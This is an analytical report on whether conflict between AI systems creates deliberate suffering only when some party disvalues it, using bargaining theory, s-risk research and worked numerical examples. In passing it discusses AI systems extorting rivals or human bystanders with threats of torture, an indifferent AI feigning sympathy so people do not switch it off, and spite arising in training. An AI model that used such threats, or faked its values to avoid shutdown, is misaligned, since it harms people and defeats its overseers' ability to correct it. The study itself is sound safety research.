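# Does conflict between AI systems produce suffering only when some party cares about suffering?

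## What is the claim, and what must one know to judge it?

Researchers who study extreme risks from artificial intelligence worry about AI systems fighting each other as well as about AI systems turning on people. In the usual scenario, rival companies or states have each built a very powerful system, and the two systems want the same land or energy supply. One threatens to do something harmful unless the other gives way. If the threat is to torture a vast number of conscious beings and the other system refuses, the conflict could cause more misery than all of human history has contained, whereas carrying out a threat to wreck factories might cause no suffering at all.

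Whether conflict between AI systems produces suffering depends largely on what the systems would threaten each other with. Some writers think these systems would nearly always threaten factories. A threat works only if its target cares about the threatened outcome, and these writers expect most badly designed AI systems not to care about suffering. If these writers are right, an AI system that shares humanity's horror of suffering gives its rivals a way to extort it.

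The claim has a strict and a broad version. The *strict claim* is that the parties to a conflict deliberately create suffering only if one of them disvalues it, that is, counts it as bad. The *broad claim* is that they do so only if someone, whether or not they are a party to the conflict, disvalues suffering, is believed by others to disvalue it, or wants it. Both need testing, because a single case could refute the strict claim without refuting the broad one. For example, two AI systems with no interest in suffering might fight over a planet where humans control the power stations, and one of them might threaten the humans to get the power. The threat could work because the humans disvalue suffering, even though neither AI system does. The broad claim allows for such cases, so it is much less reassuring in any world that still has people.

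### Suffering on a cosmic scale

An *s-risk*, or suffering risk, is a risk of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to make such events less likely, uses this 2016 definition from Althaus and Gloor in its *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. The Center measures these events against the whole long-term future, so even the worst episodes of the past are small in comparison. Suffering on that scale depends on intelligent life, or its machines, settling space. It may also depend on software being able to suffer, which would let a threatener create victims by copying a program. The Center calls the idea that digital minds can suffer philosophically controversial. Anyone who rejects it should expect threats of suffering to be smaller, since the victims would have to be people or animals with bodies.

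Following a typology by Tobias Baumann, the Center sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. *Incidental* suffering is a by-product of some large undertaking. A future civilisation might exploit digital minds for computing, simulate evolution in enough detail that the simulated animals feel pain, or spread wildlife through space without considering the animals' welfare. The closest existing example is factory farming, which causes suffering as a by-product of producing cheap meat. It has killed at least 10 billion land animals a year since 1970, and about 70 billion a year by 2020. *Agential* suffering is harm that intelligent beings with a lot of resources inflict on purpose, for example out of malice or revenge. *Natural* suffering, such as that of wild animals today, occurs without anyone causing it.

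A threat of torture counts as agential, even if it involves no malice. The Center points out that an AI system could create suffering on an enormous scale without wanting it in any deeper sense, if the suffering served its goals. In both versions of the claim, "deliberately" therefore covers suffering that someone inflicts as a means to an end, as well as suffering that someone enjoys or thinks deserved.

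Neither version covers incidental suffering. A system that gives suffering no weight has no reason to threaten to cause it when its rival is equally indifferent, but it has no reason to avoid causing it either. If the most efficient way to fight a war involved using digital minds that suffer, such a system would use them. A person can therefore accept the strict claim and still expect a world run by such systems to contain immense suffering.

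### Goals that leave suffering out

A *misaligned* system is one whose goals differ from those its makers, or humanity, would endorse. The term covers both systems with unrecognisable goals and systems that share most human values but have a few badly wrong. An *indifferent* system is one whose goals give suffering no weight, positive or negative. A *suffering-averse* system counts suffering as bad in itself and will give something up to prevent it. Much of the argument over the strict claim depends on how often misaligned systems are also indifferent, which the definitions alone cannot settle.

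The standard example of an indifferent system is the *paperclip maximiser*, an imaginary AI that wants only to have as many paperclips as possible. "Wants" here means only that it picks whatever actions lead to more paperclips. The orthogonality thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. It is the usual reply to an objection people often raise when they first meet the example, that anything clever enough to take over the world would see how silly the goal was. On this account, intelligence is skill at achieving one's goals, so a better understanding of the world makes the paperclip maximiser better at making paperclips.

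An AI that is indifferent to suffering is also unlikely to change itself. As the Center notes, an agent judges every plan by its current goals, including plans to change those goals, so it will tend to keep them and build them into its successors. A paperclip maximiser, for example, would have reason not to become compassionate, because it would then make fewer paperclips. But the orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build. Someone could accept it and still think that systems trained on human text and human approval will seldom be indifferent to suffering.

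A system's goals determine what others can threaten it with. A *threat* is a declared intention to harm another party unless it complies, and *extortion* is the use of a threat to get resources or concessions that the threatener would not otherwise get. The threatener's *leverage* is how bad the threatened act would be for the target, by the target's own values. A rival could gain leverage over a paperclip maximiser by threatening to melt a billion paperclips, but not by threatening to torture a billion people, unless the torture would also reduce the number of paperclips.

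"Aligned" also has two meanings here. A *value-aligned* system holds human values as its own goals, while an *intent-aligned* system tries to do what a particular person or group wants, whatever that may be. A rival could threaten a value-aligned system with suffering because the system itself would find it terrible. An intent-aligned system might have no attitude of its own toward suffering, but the people it serves care about it, so the system would take a threat against them seriously. According to the Center, aligning AI systems with human intent appears neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks.

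### How bargaining breaks down

A successful threat need not hurt anyone, because the target complies and the threatener gets what it wanted. Suffering on the scale of an s-risk requires both a threat that involves suffering and a breakdown in bargaining that leads the threatener to carry it out. An *executed threat* is one that the threatener carries out because the target did not comply or because the parties misjudged each other.

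War destroys things, so there is nearly always some settlement that both sides would have preferred to fighting. This makes it puzzling that two very intelligent parties would ever go to war. Suppose two systems, A and B, contest a prize worth 100 to each. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 in the fighting. War is then worth 40 to each on average (half of 100, less 10), so both do better under any division that gives each more than 40, such as 50 to 50 or 55 to 45.

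The political scientist James Fearon took up this puzzle in his 1995 work on rationalist explanations for war. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* extends Fearon's answer to AGIs, meaning AI systems with general abilities at or beyond the human level. Clifton defines costly conflict as any outcome that all the parties like less than another they could have had. He argues informally that, apart from a few implausible exceptions, rational agents end up in costly conflict for one of three reasons.

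**Private information.** Suppose A does not know how much damage a war would do to B. A thinks there is a four-in-five chance that the damage would be 30, in which case B would accept anything over 20. There is a one-in-five chance that the damage would be only 10, and then B would hold out for 40. A could offer 40, which B would accept in either case, and keep 60. Or A could offer slightly more than 20 and keep nearly 80, with a one-in-five risk of a war that is worth 40 to A. The lower offer gives A about 72 on average, so A makes it, and one time in five there is a war that both sides would have given something up to avoid. Proof of how much damage B would suffer would remove the problem, and sometimes the mere possibility of proof leads everyone to disclose, because silence looks like weakness. But B may be unable to prove its strength without showing A the secret weapon it relies on.

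An **inability to commit** can cause conflict. A and B are equally powerful today, but B is growing fast, and A expects B to be able to dominate it in ten years. B is willing to promise not to exploit its advantage, or to compensate A for being weaker. But nothing would make B keep its promise later, so A attacks now.

**Incompatible commitments.** Each side sees the benefit of committing early. A binds itself to accept no less than 60 of the 100 and to punish any lower offer. B, not knowing this, does the same. The two demands add up to 120, and neither system can back down. Each may have made the best choice available given what it could guess about the other.

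AI systems might escape these traps more easily than states do, because they could let a rival inspect copies of themselves or jointly build a successor whose goal is to keep to a treaty. Clifton gives several reasons for doubt. When new systems are first competing, one that stops to build a more transparent successor could fall behind. Systems may also be able to start a destructive war some time before they can redesign themselves or read a rival's inner workings. And a very complex civilisation may have no short way to summarise its willingness to fight, so a rival could learn it only by running simulations of that civilisation that take a lot of computing power.

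Incompatible commitments are the hardest of the three to solve, because being able to keep promises doesn't stop two parties from making promises that clash. Clifton suggests a set of fallbacks. If the parties' first commitments conflict, they go to a second bargaining process, and if those commitments conflict, to a third.

Once a target has refused a demand, torturing its people uses up the threatener's resources and gains it nothing in that dispute, so a threat is believable only if the threatener has bound itself to carry it out or has a reputation to keep up. The ability to bind itself to a treaty also lets an AI system bind itself to a threat. Clifton warns that more credible commitments could lead actors to commit to threats more often, with greater losses overall, and lists private information and miscoordination as ways threats come to be carried out.

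The arithmetic is the same whatever is threatened, whether the 10 units lost in a war are paperclips or people's lives. Bargaining theory can give a reason to expect that some threats will be carried out, even between very capable systems. The strict claim is then about what share of those threats would involve suffering. The theory also assumes that each side would rather not fight. Clifton allows for exceptions such as spite, where one agent values the other's loss for its own sake, but thinks pure spite is unlikely.

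### Who makes the claim

The strict claim appears mostly in online discussion. Dawn Drescher, who works on funding for AI safety projects, asked readers of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two sites that host much of the debate about AI risk, *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that conflict between misaligned systems would be an s-risk, arguing that a paperclip maximiser can't be blackmailed with threats to simulate torture.

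Garrett Baker went further in a LessWrong exchange, listed under *All of Dawn Drescher's Comments + Replies*. "I don't care about wars between unaligned AIs", Baker wrote, even if such wars are common. In a war, each side may push the world towards the opposite of what its enemy wants. But Baker argued that the AIs' values have nothing to do with Baker's own, so the inverses of those values don't either. For example, the opposite of a universe full of paperclips is a universe without any, and a person who cares about people has no stake in either.

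Baker gave two supporting arguments. The first was that even human wars against the likes of Hitler have not produced suffering so bad that one would give up the world to stop it. The second was that wars end, since neither side would start one that it expected to last forever. Both are weaker than the argument about inverted goals. Hitler's victims had bodies and could die, which may not be true of victims in software, and incompatible commitments can draw both sides into a war that neither expected. Baker's conclusion is also broader than the strict claim. It covers everything that happens in a war between misaligned systems, including the incidental suffering of whatever minds they use to fight it, and the argument about inverted goals does not rule out that suffering.

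Drescher, who ranks s-risks above alignment, conceded that hell is quite unlikely if alignment proves so hard that nobody can get any semblance of human values into a machine. The disagreement is over whether alignment will fail that completely. Drescher thought that even GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, sounded "pretty aligned to me, maybe dangerously so". Drescher also worried that a system that cares nothing for human values, but imitates them because doing so is useful, could still bring about hell, and with a higher probability than usual.

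## What would two AI systems indifferent to suffering threaten each other with?

If alignment fails as completely as Baker expects, the most powerful AI systems will give suffering no weight. Two such systems might still threaten each other, and they might carry out some of those threats, because bargaining can break down between any two parties. Their threats would depend on what each stands to lose.

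An AI system indifferent to suffering loses nothing when a rival creates suffering, so it has no reason to give in to a threat to create it. Carrying out the threat would also use matter, energy and computing power that the rival could have put toward its own goals, whether the suffering minds had bodies or ran as software. If the rival is indifferent too, it would gain nothing in return. It will therefore prefer any threat that would set the target back more than carrying it out would set back the rival itself, and if it has no such threat, it will do better to make none.

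In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Tobias Baumann gives an example in which Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that would wipe out everything Bob has but cost her $500, and she demands $1,000 from him not to press it. Baumann thinks extortion works well only if three conditions hold to a sufficient degree. The threatener must have a lot to gain compared with what it could lose, the target must have little to gain from refusing compared with what it could lose, and the threatened act must hurt the target much more than the threatener. In the example, Alice could gain $1,000 or lose $500. By refusing, Bob saves $1,000 if she is bluffing and loses a further $9,000 if she isn't. Pressing the button would cost Bob 20 times as much as it would cost Alice.

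If the button still costs Alice $500 but tortures strangers, and Bob cares only about money, the ratio of 20 drops to zero. Bob saves $1,000 by refusing and loses nothing if Alice presses the button, so he refuses whether or not he believes her. Alice gains nothing by making the threat more credible or the torture worse.

Threatening an indifferent system with suffering is useless for deterrence as well as for extortion. Baumann supposes that Bob has a button of his own, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If Bob is certain to retaliate, pressing Alice's button costs her $2,500 and him $11,000. His loss is then only 4.4 times hers, which makes extortion much less attractive. But if Bob's button spent his $1,000 on torturing strangers, and Alice cared only about money, her cost would stay at $500 while his rose to $11,000. The ratio would rise from 20 to 22, so his threat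 wouldn't deter her.

Baumann notes that a threatener may hold back from a threat that would damage something it values itself. A system indifferent to suffering has no such reason to avoid threatening torture, and would use that threat as readily as any other against a target that cared about suffering. The leverage argument covers only pairs of indifferent systems, so it gives no reason to expect such a system to show restraint toward a rival that does care.

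### Nash's game of threats

In a real conflict, each side could do many different things to the other, and both would be choosing at once. The mathematician John Nash worked out a way to compare these options in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), which extended his earlier theory of bargaining to situations in which threats play a role. His two players have partly opposed interests and can talk and make binding agreements. He treats their possible actions as abstract objects "without special qualities" and considers only how much each player likes or dislikes the results.

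In Nash's bargaining theory, torturing a million people differs from flooding a warehouse only in how the two players value each outcome. The victims are not players, so their pain affects the bargaining only if one of the players cares about it. Nash assumes from the start that threats work only through the target's preferences, so his theory can't serve as independent evidence for that claim. It does add a way to rank threats when a player has several.

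*Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) describes the game for the case of transferable payoffs, where the players value some commodity such as money equally and can pass it to each other. Each player first declares what it will do if negotiations break down. The payoffs that would result are called the disagreement point. The players then choose the joint plan with the largest total payoff and share the gain over the disagreement point equally.

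A little algebra shows what makes a good threat. Let *s* be the largest total, and let *p* and *q* be what players 1 and 2 would get if talks failed. Player 1 receives *p* plus half the gain from agreeing, which is

*p* + ½(*s* − *p* − *q*) = ½*s* + ½(*p* − *q*).

Only the difference between *p* and *q* affects the division. Player 1 wants it as large as possible and player 2 wants it as small as possible, so the choice of threats is a zero-sum game in which player 1's score is player 1's payoff minus player 2's. Every such game has a *value*, the score that player 1 can guarantee and that player 2 can keep player 1 from exceeding. Player 1 gets half of the total plus half of that value, and player 2 gets the rest.

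Kohlberg and Neyman illustrate this with a game in which player 1 chooses between "up" and "down". Up produces a total of 6, and player 2 decides whether player 1 gets 1 or 2 of it. Down gives both players nothing. If neither player can make binding threats, player 2 takes 5 and player 1 accepts 1, because playing down would leave player 1 worse off. Once player 1 can commit to playing down if talks fail, the difference game has a value of zero and the players get 3 each. Kohlberg and Neyman then change one number, so that player 1 can lose 1 by carrying out the threat. Player 1's share falls to 2.5, even though nobody carries out the threat.

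Each unit of damage that a threat would do to the rival adds half a unit to the threatener's share, and each unit the threatener would lose by carrying it out takes half a unit away. Some older theories of bargaining left out the second effect. Kohlberg and Neyman quote the economist Lloyd Shapley admitting that his approach did not distinguish threats that damage only the target from threats that damage both parties. The omission would matter for threats to create suffering, because creating it on a large scale takes a lot of resources.

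Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, show that for two players with transferable payoffs and full information, the main solutions that let the players choose their threats all coincide, including those of Nash, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten, so this formula is not peculiar to one theorist. But Kalai and Kalai present it largely as a guide for an arbitrator who wants an efficient and fair result, and they say they are not trying to describe how people actually negotiate. Applying it to AI systems requires the further assumption that they would bargain roughly according to their power to hurt each other.

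The formula also depends on Nash's assumption that players are bound by the threats they declare. In *Commitments to threat strategies in Nash bargaining* (1993), players can choose whether to bind themselves, and the result stays essentially the same for two players but changes with more. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (2015), Abreu and Pearce found that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the players meet repeatedly and can sign contracts.

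Baumann is less sure that threats would work between very capable systems. If two systems could read each other's source code, the target might commit to refusing, and the threatener would foresee this and make no threat. Or the threatener might commit to following through, and the target would foresee this and give in. Baumann sees no obvious solution. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) includes extortion among the dangers of AI agents that can bind themselves, and suggests limiting that power. Whether systems would make threats at all has little bearing on whether one indifferent system would threaten another with suffering, because even a perfectly credible threat won't work if the target doesn't mind what is threatened.

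### Dividing 100 units

An example invented for this report shows how the ranking works. Systems A and B can share 100 units of energy if they agree. If talks fail and neither does anything further, each has 40. Each can also commit to one of two hostile acts if talks fail. It can use 5 units to destroy property worth 30 units to the other system, or use 5 units to create suffering that the other would give up *d* units to prevent. For an indifferent system, *d* is 0.

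By Nash's formula, each system should pick the act for which the other's loss minus its own is largest. Destroying property scores 30 − 5 = 25 and doing nothing scores 0. Creating suffering scores *d* − 5, where *d* is the other system's loss from the suffering. An indifferent system loses nothing, so *d* is 0 and the score is −5. The table shows A's share of the 100 units for each pair of commitments between two indifferent systems.

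| | B does nothing | B destroys property | B creates suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A does nothing** | 50 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| **A destroys property** | 62.5 | 50 | 65 |
| **A creates suffering** | 47.5 | 35 | 50 |

Each system gets the most by threatening property, whatever the other does, so both threaten it and split the energy 50 to 50. If A threatened suffering instead, it would get 35, less than the 37.5 it would get by making no threat. The threat of suffering weakens A's position because B knows that if talks failed, A would use up resources on an act that does B no harm.

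The threats to property cancel out, and each system gets the 50 it would have had if neither could threaten. This happens whenever two sides are equally placed. *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) gives the simplest example, in which two players divide 100 and each gets 50 because the difference game has a value of zero. In a game from *Counter-terrorism analysis using cooperative game theory* (2021), carrying out the best threats would leave each side with −2, while cooperation gives each side 2, and neither pays the other.

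Yet neither system would want to drop its threat alone, because its share would fall from 50 to 37.5. The threats also make failed talks much worse, since each system would have 5 if both carried out their threats, compared with 40 if both did nothing. Baumann argues that most agents have an interest in measures that make extortion harder, since extortion destroys value overall, but each would like the others to do the work. Two indifferent systems would have the same interest and the same difficulty acting on it, though they would be trying to protect energy and machinery.

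When *d* is below 5, threatening suffering is still worse for the threatener than doing nothing. When *d* is between 5 and 30, the threat would gain it something, but less than a threat to property would. The threatener chooses to threaten suffering only when *d* exceeds 30. A system that would give up 10 units to prevent the suffering is not indifferent, but its rival would still threaten its factories. Slight concern about suffering is not enough to attract threats of it, because such a threat must also gain the rival more than any other threat it could make.

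The threshold of 30 depends more on the example's numbers than the result for *d* = 0 does. If creating suffering cost 15 instead of 5, *d* would have to exceed 40, and if it cost 1, *d* would have to exceed only 26. Good defences would also lower the threshold. If B had scattered its factories so widely that it would lose only 12 in an attack, suffering would be the better threat once *d* passed 12.

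The example also makes each system choose a single act, as it might have to if both acts needed the same machines. If A could do both, it would add suffering to the destruction as soon as *d* passed 5, because each unit of extra damage beyond A's own loss would improve A's share. A system that cares mildly about suffering could then face threats of suffering as well as threats to its property. None of these changes matter if B doesn't care about suffering at all. Causing it would worsen A's fallback and leave B's unchanged, so A is better off not doing it if it loses anything by the act.

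### What a paperclip maximiser stands to lose

A rival can threaten a paperclip maximiser with anything that would reduce the final number of paperclips. Melting existing paperclips is a fairly weak threat, because the steel survives and the maximiser loses only the time and energy needed to remake them. Destroying factories would do more damage by interrupting production. Taking territory could do the most, since a maximiser that permanently loses a planet or star system loses every paperclip it would have made there.

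The rival could also refuse to trade. If it has a better way of making steel, the maximiser would give something up for access, because it would make fewer paperclips without it. Whether refusing counts as extortion is debatable. Baumann defines extortion as threatening to make someone worse off than they would be by default, and trade as making both sides better off than the default. On these definitions, refusing to start trading looks like ordinary bargaining, whereas cutting off a supply that the maximiser has built its factories around looks more like a threat. Baumann admits that the default can be hard to pin down. Nash's game does not make this distinction, because doing nothing is one of the actions a player can commit to if talks fail.

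An AI system indifferent to suffering could still be threatened with it if the suffering would interfere with its goals. Suppose a paperclip maximiser runs its factories with digital workers that can feel pain, and a rival threatens to torture them until production stops. The maximiser would care about the lost production, so the threat would give the rival some leverage. But deleting the workers would stop production just as well, and would presumably take less effort than keeping them alive and in pain. An indifferent rival would choose torture only if it took less effort than other ways of stopping the work, which is possible but would require unusual circumstances.

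The maximiser can also lose only a limited amount, because the number of paperclips can't fall below zero. The worst a rival can threaten is to destroy all its paperclips and prevent it from making more. In the 100-unit example, a system with 5 units left after a war has only 5 more to lose. The worse a maximiser's prospects are without a deal, the less anyone can threaten to take from it.

Some systems indifferent to suffering would have goals that set no floor on how bad an outcome could be. If a system's goal were to minimize the number of staples, a rival could threaten to make staples, limited only by how much steel and energy it was willing to use. Such a system could be very easy to extort because its goal counts as bad something that others can produce in bulk, as suffering also can be. Carrying out the threat could fill warehouses or whole planets with staples, but it would cause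 no suffering unless the rival happened to use suffering minds to make them.

### What the argument assumes

Given its assumptions, the leverage argument is hard to dispute. It needs little more than the observation that nobody pays to avoid something that doesn't bother them. The transferable payoffs in Nash's formula matter for the exact shares and the threshold of 30, but not for the conclusion that an indifferent system gains nothing by threatening another with suffering. That conclusion depends on four other assumptions:

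- Each side knows the other's goals.
- Only two parties matter.
- Suffering costs something to create.
- Neither side has a taste for harm.

Nash's earlier paper on bargaining without threats, *The Bargaining Problem*, explicitly assumes that each side fully knows the other's tastes and preferences. The argument needs this assumption because a threatener acts on what it believes the target minds, and that belief may be wrong. Baumann's list of factors that affect extortion includes whether others know a target's true values and whether the target can misrepresent them.

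This assumption is in some tension with the risk the argument is about. In Nash's game, both sides know everything relevant and always reach a deal, so no one carries out a threat. Clifton explains that private information is one of the main reasons real bargaining fails. In many of the conflicts where AI systems carry out threats, one side is therefore probably mistaken about the other. The leverage argument still holds if the mistake is only about strength, for example because a rival hides how well it could survive a war. But a system that wrongly believes its rival minds suffering might threaten torture.

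The restriction to two parties leaves out anyone else who could be frightened into giving in. Baumann points out that most real cases of extortion involve many agents, and that carrying out a threat can make onlookers respect or fear the threatener. Kohlberg and Neyman extend Nash's solution to games with more players by measuring how much each possible group could outdo everyone else. In such a game, a third player's horror of suffering would change the value of the threats, even if the two strongest players were indifferent to suffering.

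An indifferent system gains nothing from suffering itself, so its only reason not to create suffering is that doing so uses resources. If it used none, then on this argument the system would have no reason to choose either way. Using even a tiny amount is enough to decide the matter in principle, though it might not deter a system that mistakenly believed its target cared about suffering. Creating suffering minds might also bring a net gain, if they did useful work. A system would then create them whether or not it had a rival, and the suffering would be incidental.

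Valuing suffering for its own sake would have a similar effect. In the 100-unit example, a system that valued the suffering at more than 5 units would gain by creating it, even if the other side had accepted every demand.

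## Can conflict involve deliberate suffering when neither side minds it?

Two systems that are indifferent to suffering have no reason to threaten each other with it as long as each knows what the other wants, nobody else is involved, and neither wants to cause harm for its own sake. Any of these conditions could fail in a real conflict, which would be a bigger problem for the strict claim than for the broad one.

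### Mistaken beliefs

The threatener may be mistaken about what its target cares about. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann proposes giving an AI system an extra, harmless goal for rivals to threaten instead of the things it really values. In his example, Alice makes it known that she can't bear the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If Bob believes her, he will threaten to make the sphere, even if she is only pretending.

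Suffering could play the same role as the sphere. Developers train chatbots to respond to other people's pain with sympathy, and a system that was privately indifferent would have good reason to keep showing sympathy while people could still switch it off. A rival that could judge the system only by its words and behaviour might conclude that it cared about suffering.

Suppose, as in the energy example, that system A can spend 5 units either to destroy property worth 30 units to system B or to create suffering. A thinks there is a four-in-five chance that B would give up 60 units to prevent the suffering, and a one-in-five chance that B doesn't care. By threatening the property, A can get nearly 30 for certain. If A threatens suffering and demands 50, it gets 50 four times out of five and loses 5 otherwise, for an average of 39, so it threatens suffering. A has committed to carrying out its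 threat, so if B doesn't care, B refuses and A creates suffering that neither of them minds.

With these numbers, threatening suffering works better for A than threatening property only if A puts the chance that B cares about suffering above about 64%. If B had protected its property so well that it would lose only 12 in an attack, a chance of about 31% would be enough.

An indifferent B gains from the mistake. It would have to pay nearly 30 to protect its factories, but it can refuse a threat of torture without losing anything. An indifferent system might therefore pretend to be compassionate to draw threats away from its property. Baumann considers the same trick when he asks whether Alice might do better to fake her new goal than to adopt it. But he says Bob might see through the pretence and go back to threatening what she really values.

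Talking wouldn't clear up the confusion, because a system that cared about suffering would have reason to claim indifference to avoid threats, and an indifferent one would have reason to claim concern. Neither claim would be very credible. Baumann hopes that advanced AI systems could check by running faithful simulations of each other. That would make mistakes rarer, but Clifton's doubts about whether rivals could read each other early on, or could ever summarise a very complex civilisation, apply here too. A might also discover the truth only after binding itself to a threat, which it would then carry out even though both sides knew it was pointless.

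The strict claim is false in this case. The broad claim still holds because it covers suffering that someone is believed to disvalue, provided that the relevant belief is the one the threatener held when it made the commitment. But this makes the broad claim less comforting, because it is no longer enough for powerful systems to be indifferent to suffering if they don't also appear indifferent.

### The people a system serves

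An AI system may be indifferent to suffering while its *principals*, the people it acts for, are not. Baumann imagines an AI system that controls important financial or economic resources and uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer what people want from their behavior. Because the system serves those preferences, other AI systems would have an incentive to extort it. He suggests they might threaten whatever violates human preferences most effectively, such as killing people, if they had the power to do so.

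Killing need not involve much suffering, and a threatener would choose torture instead only if the same resources spent on torture would frighten the principals more. Torture might well do so, because many people think some fates are worse than death, and because a threatener can keep hurting the same victim but can kill each person only once.

Most people also care more about their families and their own country than about strangers, and some would not care at all about minds that run as software. A threat to simulate the torture of a billion strangers might move a government less than a threat to a thousand of its citizens. These differences in concern would tend to keep the suffering below a cosmic scale. They might not if the system had inferred a general rule from what people say, such as that suffering is bad whoever feels it. The system might then respond to threats that would leave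 most of its principals unmoved.

Whether this refutes the strict claim depends on who counts as a party. A country is normally considered a party to a war that its drones are fighting. If the same applies to AI systems, a government that sends one into a conflict is a party, and the strict claim holds because one of the parties disvalues suffering. If only the AI systems count as parties, the strict claim fails. The broad claim holds either way. Under both definitions, showing that suffering won't be used as leverage requires showing that the AI systems are indifferent to it, and that the people they answer to are also indifferent or can no longer influence the systems.

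That last condition may sometimes be met. If a company's owners lost control of their AI system, or told it to maximise profits and could no longer change its instructions, a threat to torture the owners might have no effect on the system. A rival that didn't know this could still make the threat, so mistaken beliefs could still be a problem.

Principals can also want suffering themselves. A dictator could order an obedient AI system, otherwise indifferent to suffering, to torture captured enemies. The broad claim allows for this case, since it covers suffering that anyone wants.

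### Bystanders

A system at war may threaten bystanders with suffering to get something from them. For example, it might threaten the humans who control a contested planet's power stations. It might also use threats to get a safe route or a promise to stay neutral.

Some people who discuss s-risks online argue that even one aligned AI system would give other systems a reason to make such threats, because they could blackmail it by harming humans who are alive now. The size of the risk would then depend on whether the future contains several powerful AI systems or only one.

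A sceptic could reply that many things have to happen first. Someone has to solve alignment, another AI system has to appear before the first has taken control of everything, and the misaligned system has to prefer this kind of blackmail to its other options. The sceptic could add that if the victims are simulations, the threatener would also have to solve the hard problem of consciousness, which is to explain why any physical process comes with experience, and then prove its answer to the target, because a target that doesn't know whether the simulations can feel has no reason to give in.

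The defender of the argument thinks the scenario becomes likely in a world with 10 to 100 AI systems. If each system had an independent 5% chance of caring about suffering, the chance that at least one cared would be about 40% among 10 systems and over 99% among 100. But systems built by similar methods would probably be alike in whether they cared, so the real chances could be much lower.

The lack of proof that simulations can feel would make threats against them require more computation, but wouldn't rule them out. If a target thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that they can feel, it might give up about a tenth of what it would if it were sure, and the threatener could make up the difference by running ten times as many copies. This doubt doesn't apply to threats against living people, whose ability to suffer nobody seriously questions.

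Threats of suffering can also reach many targets at once. Baumann notes that a threat to kill Alice is also a threat to the relatives who don't want her to die, and that a threatener may prefer an act that puts pressure on the whole family. Similarly, a single act of torture disturbs everyone who minds torture, whereas destroying B's factories hurts only B. Suppose ten governments would each pay 4 units to prevent such an act, which would cost A 5. A wouldn't gain by threatening any one of them alone, but together they would pay 40, more than the 30 B would pay to save its factories. A would still have to collect the money, and each government would prefer that the others paid.

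Having more than one threatener could be worse. If A and B each bind themselves to torture captives unless a neutral power joins their side, the neutral power can't satisfy both. At least one of them will carry out its threat, even if the neutral power is willing to do whatever anyone asks.

A distant civilisation would be harder to threaten. Messages and evidence might take thousands of years to reach it, and it could offer only what it was able to send or willing to leave alone. It might still be worth threatening over something easy to do from far away, such as staying out of a contested region.

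In all these cases the strict claim fails and the broad claim holds. Minding suffering is not enough to make a bystander worth threatening, though. After a complete takeover, the surviving humans would still hate torture, but they would have nothing left to hand over, so a system that cared only about paperclips would have no reason to threaten them.

### Wanting to do harm

The threatener so far has wanted harm only as a way to get something. Clifton describes a spectrum of *conflict-prone preferences*, which make fighting itself less unattractive. Pure spite is one extreme. Another is unforgivingness, where an agent would rather punish its opponent forever than accept any settlement but the one it wants. Clifton thinks both extremes are unlikely, but milder preferences on the spectrum would also make war more likely.

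In the earlier example, two systems contest a prize of 100, and each would lose 10 in a war and accept anything over 40 to avoid one. If each system counts a unit gained by the other as a loss of a third of a unit to itself, the other's loss of 10 in a war partly offsets its own, and each holds out for at least 45. If each counts the other's gains as heavily as its own losses, neither will accept less than 50, and only an even split can prevent a war. If each counts the other's gains twice as heavily, each demands more than 53, and no division of the 100 can satisfy both.

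*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, defines spite as an intrinsic motivation, at least under some conditions, to frustrate other agents' preferences. A spiteful system need not want suffering for its own sake. It would attack whatever its enemy cares about, destroying a paperclip maximiser's paperclips or torturing people who hate torture. Two spiteful systems that were both indifferent to suffering would do more damage to each other's factories than systems without spite, but the strict claim would still hold. It would fail only if their spite extended to humans who got in the way.

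#### How training could produce spite

Spite could emerge from training even if nobody intended it. Clifton points out that if developers select the agents that do best relative to their opponents, an agent can benefit from giving up some of its own score to lower someone else's. Suppose one agent has 10 points and its opponent has 12. By spending 3 points to cost the opponent 6, the first agent ends up ahead, 7 to 6, and developers who keep the higher-scoring agent will keep that one. Macé and colleagues add that human demonstrations could teach an AI system to retaliate even when it gains nothing.

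Spite can also pay by changing how others behave. This possibility has been a subject of evolutionary game theory, which studies the strategies that spread when the more successful ones leave more descendants. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, use a game in which player *i* chooses an amount *a*ᵢ, the other player chooses *a*ⱼ, and player *i* receives

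*a*ᵢ(κ*a*ⱼ + *m* − *a*ᵢ).

κ measures how much each player's activity helps or hurts the other. With κ = −1 and *m* = 30, the game is like two players running machines on a shared site, where each machine earns 30 minus the total number of machines. Two selfish players settle on 10 machines each, so each machine earns 10 and each player earns 100.

Replace one of them with a player who counts each unit the other earns as a third of a unit lost. This player runs 12 machines, because the extra ones reduce the other's earnings, and the selfish player's best response is to cut back to 9. Each machine now earns 9, so the spiteful player makes 108 and the selfish one makes 81. If both are spiteful, each runs 11.25 machines and makes about 84, less than the 100 each would make if both were selfish. But a selfish newcomer facing a spiteful player would make only 81, so the spite persists. Possajennikov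 (2000), in *On the evolutionary stability of altruistic and spiteful preferences*, found that the stable weight on the other player's earnings in this game is κ/(2 − κ), which is −1/3 here. When κ is positive, the weight is too, so players evolve to value each other's earnings.

The spiteful player does well because the other player can see its spite and backs down. In an earlier working paper, *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, Possajennikov found that only selfish preferences are stable when the players have incomplete information. Spite also lowers a player's own earnings against an opponent that won't adjust. If the other player runs 10 machines no matter what, the spiteful player runs about 11.7 and makes about 97, but it could have made 100 by being selfish.

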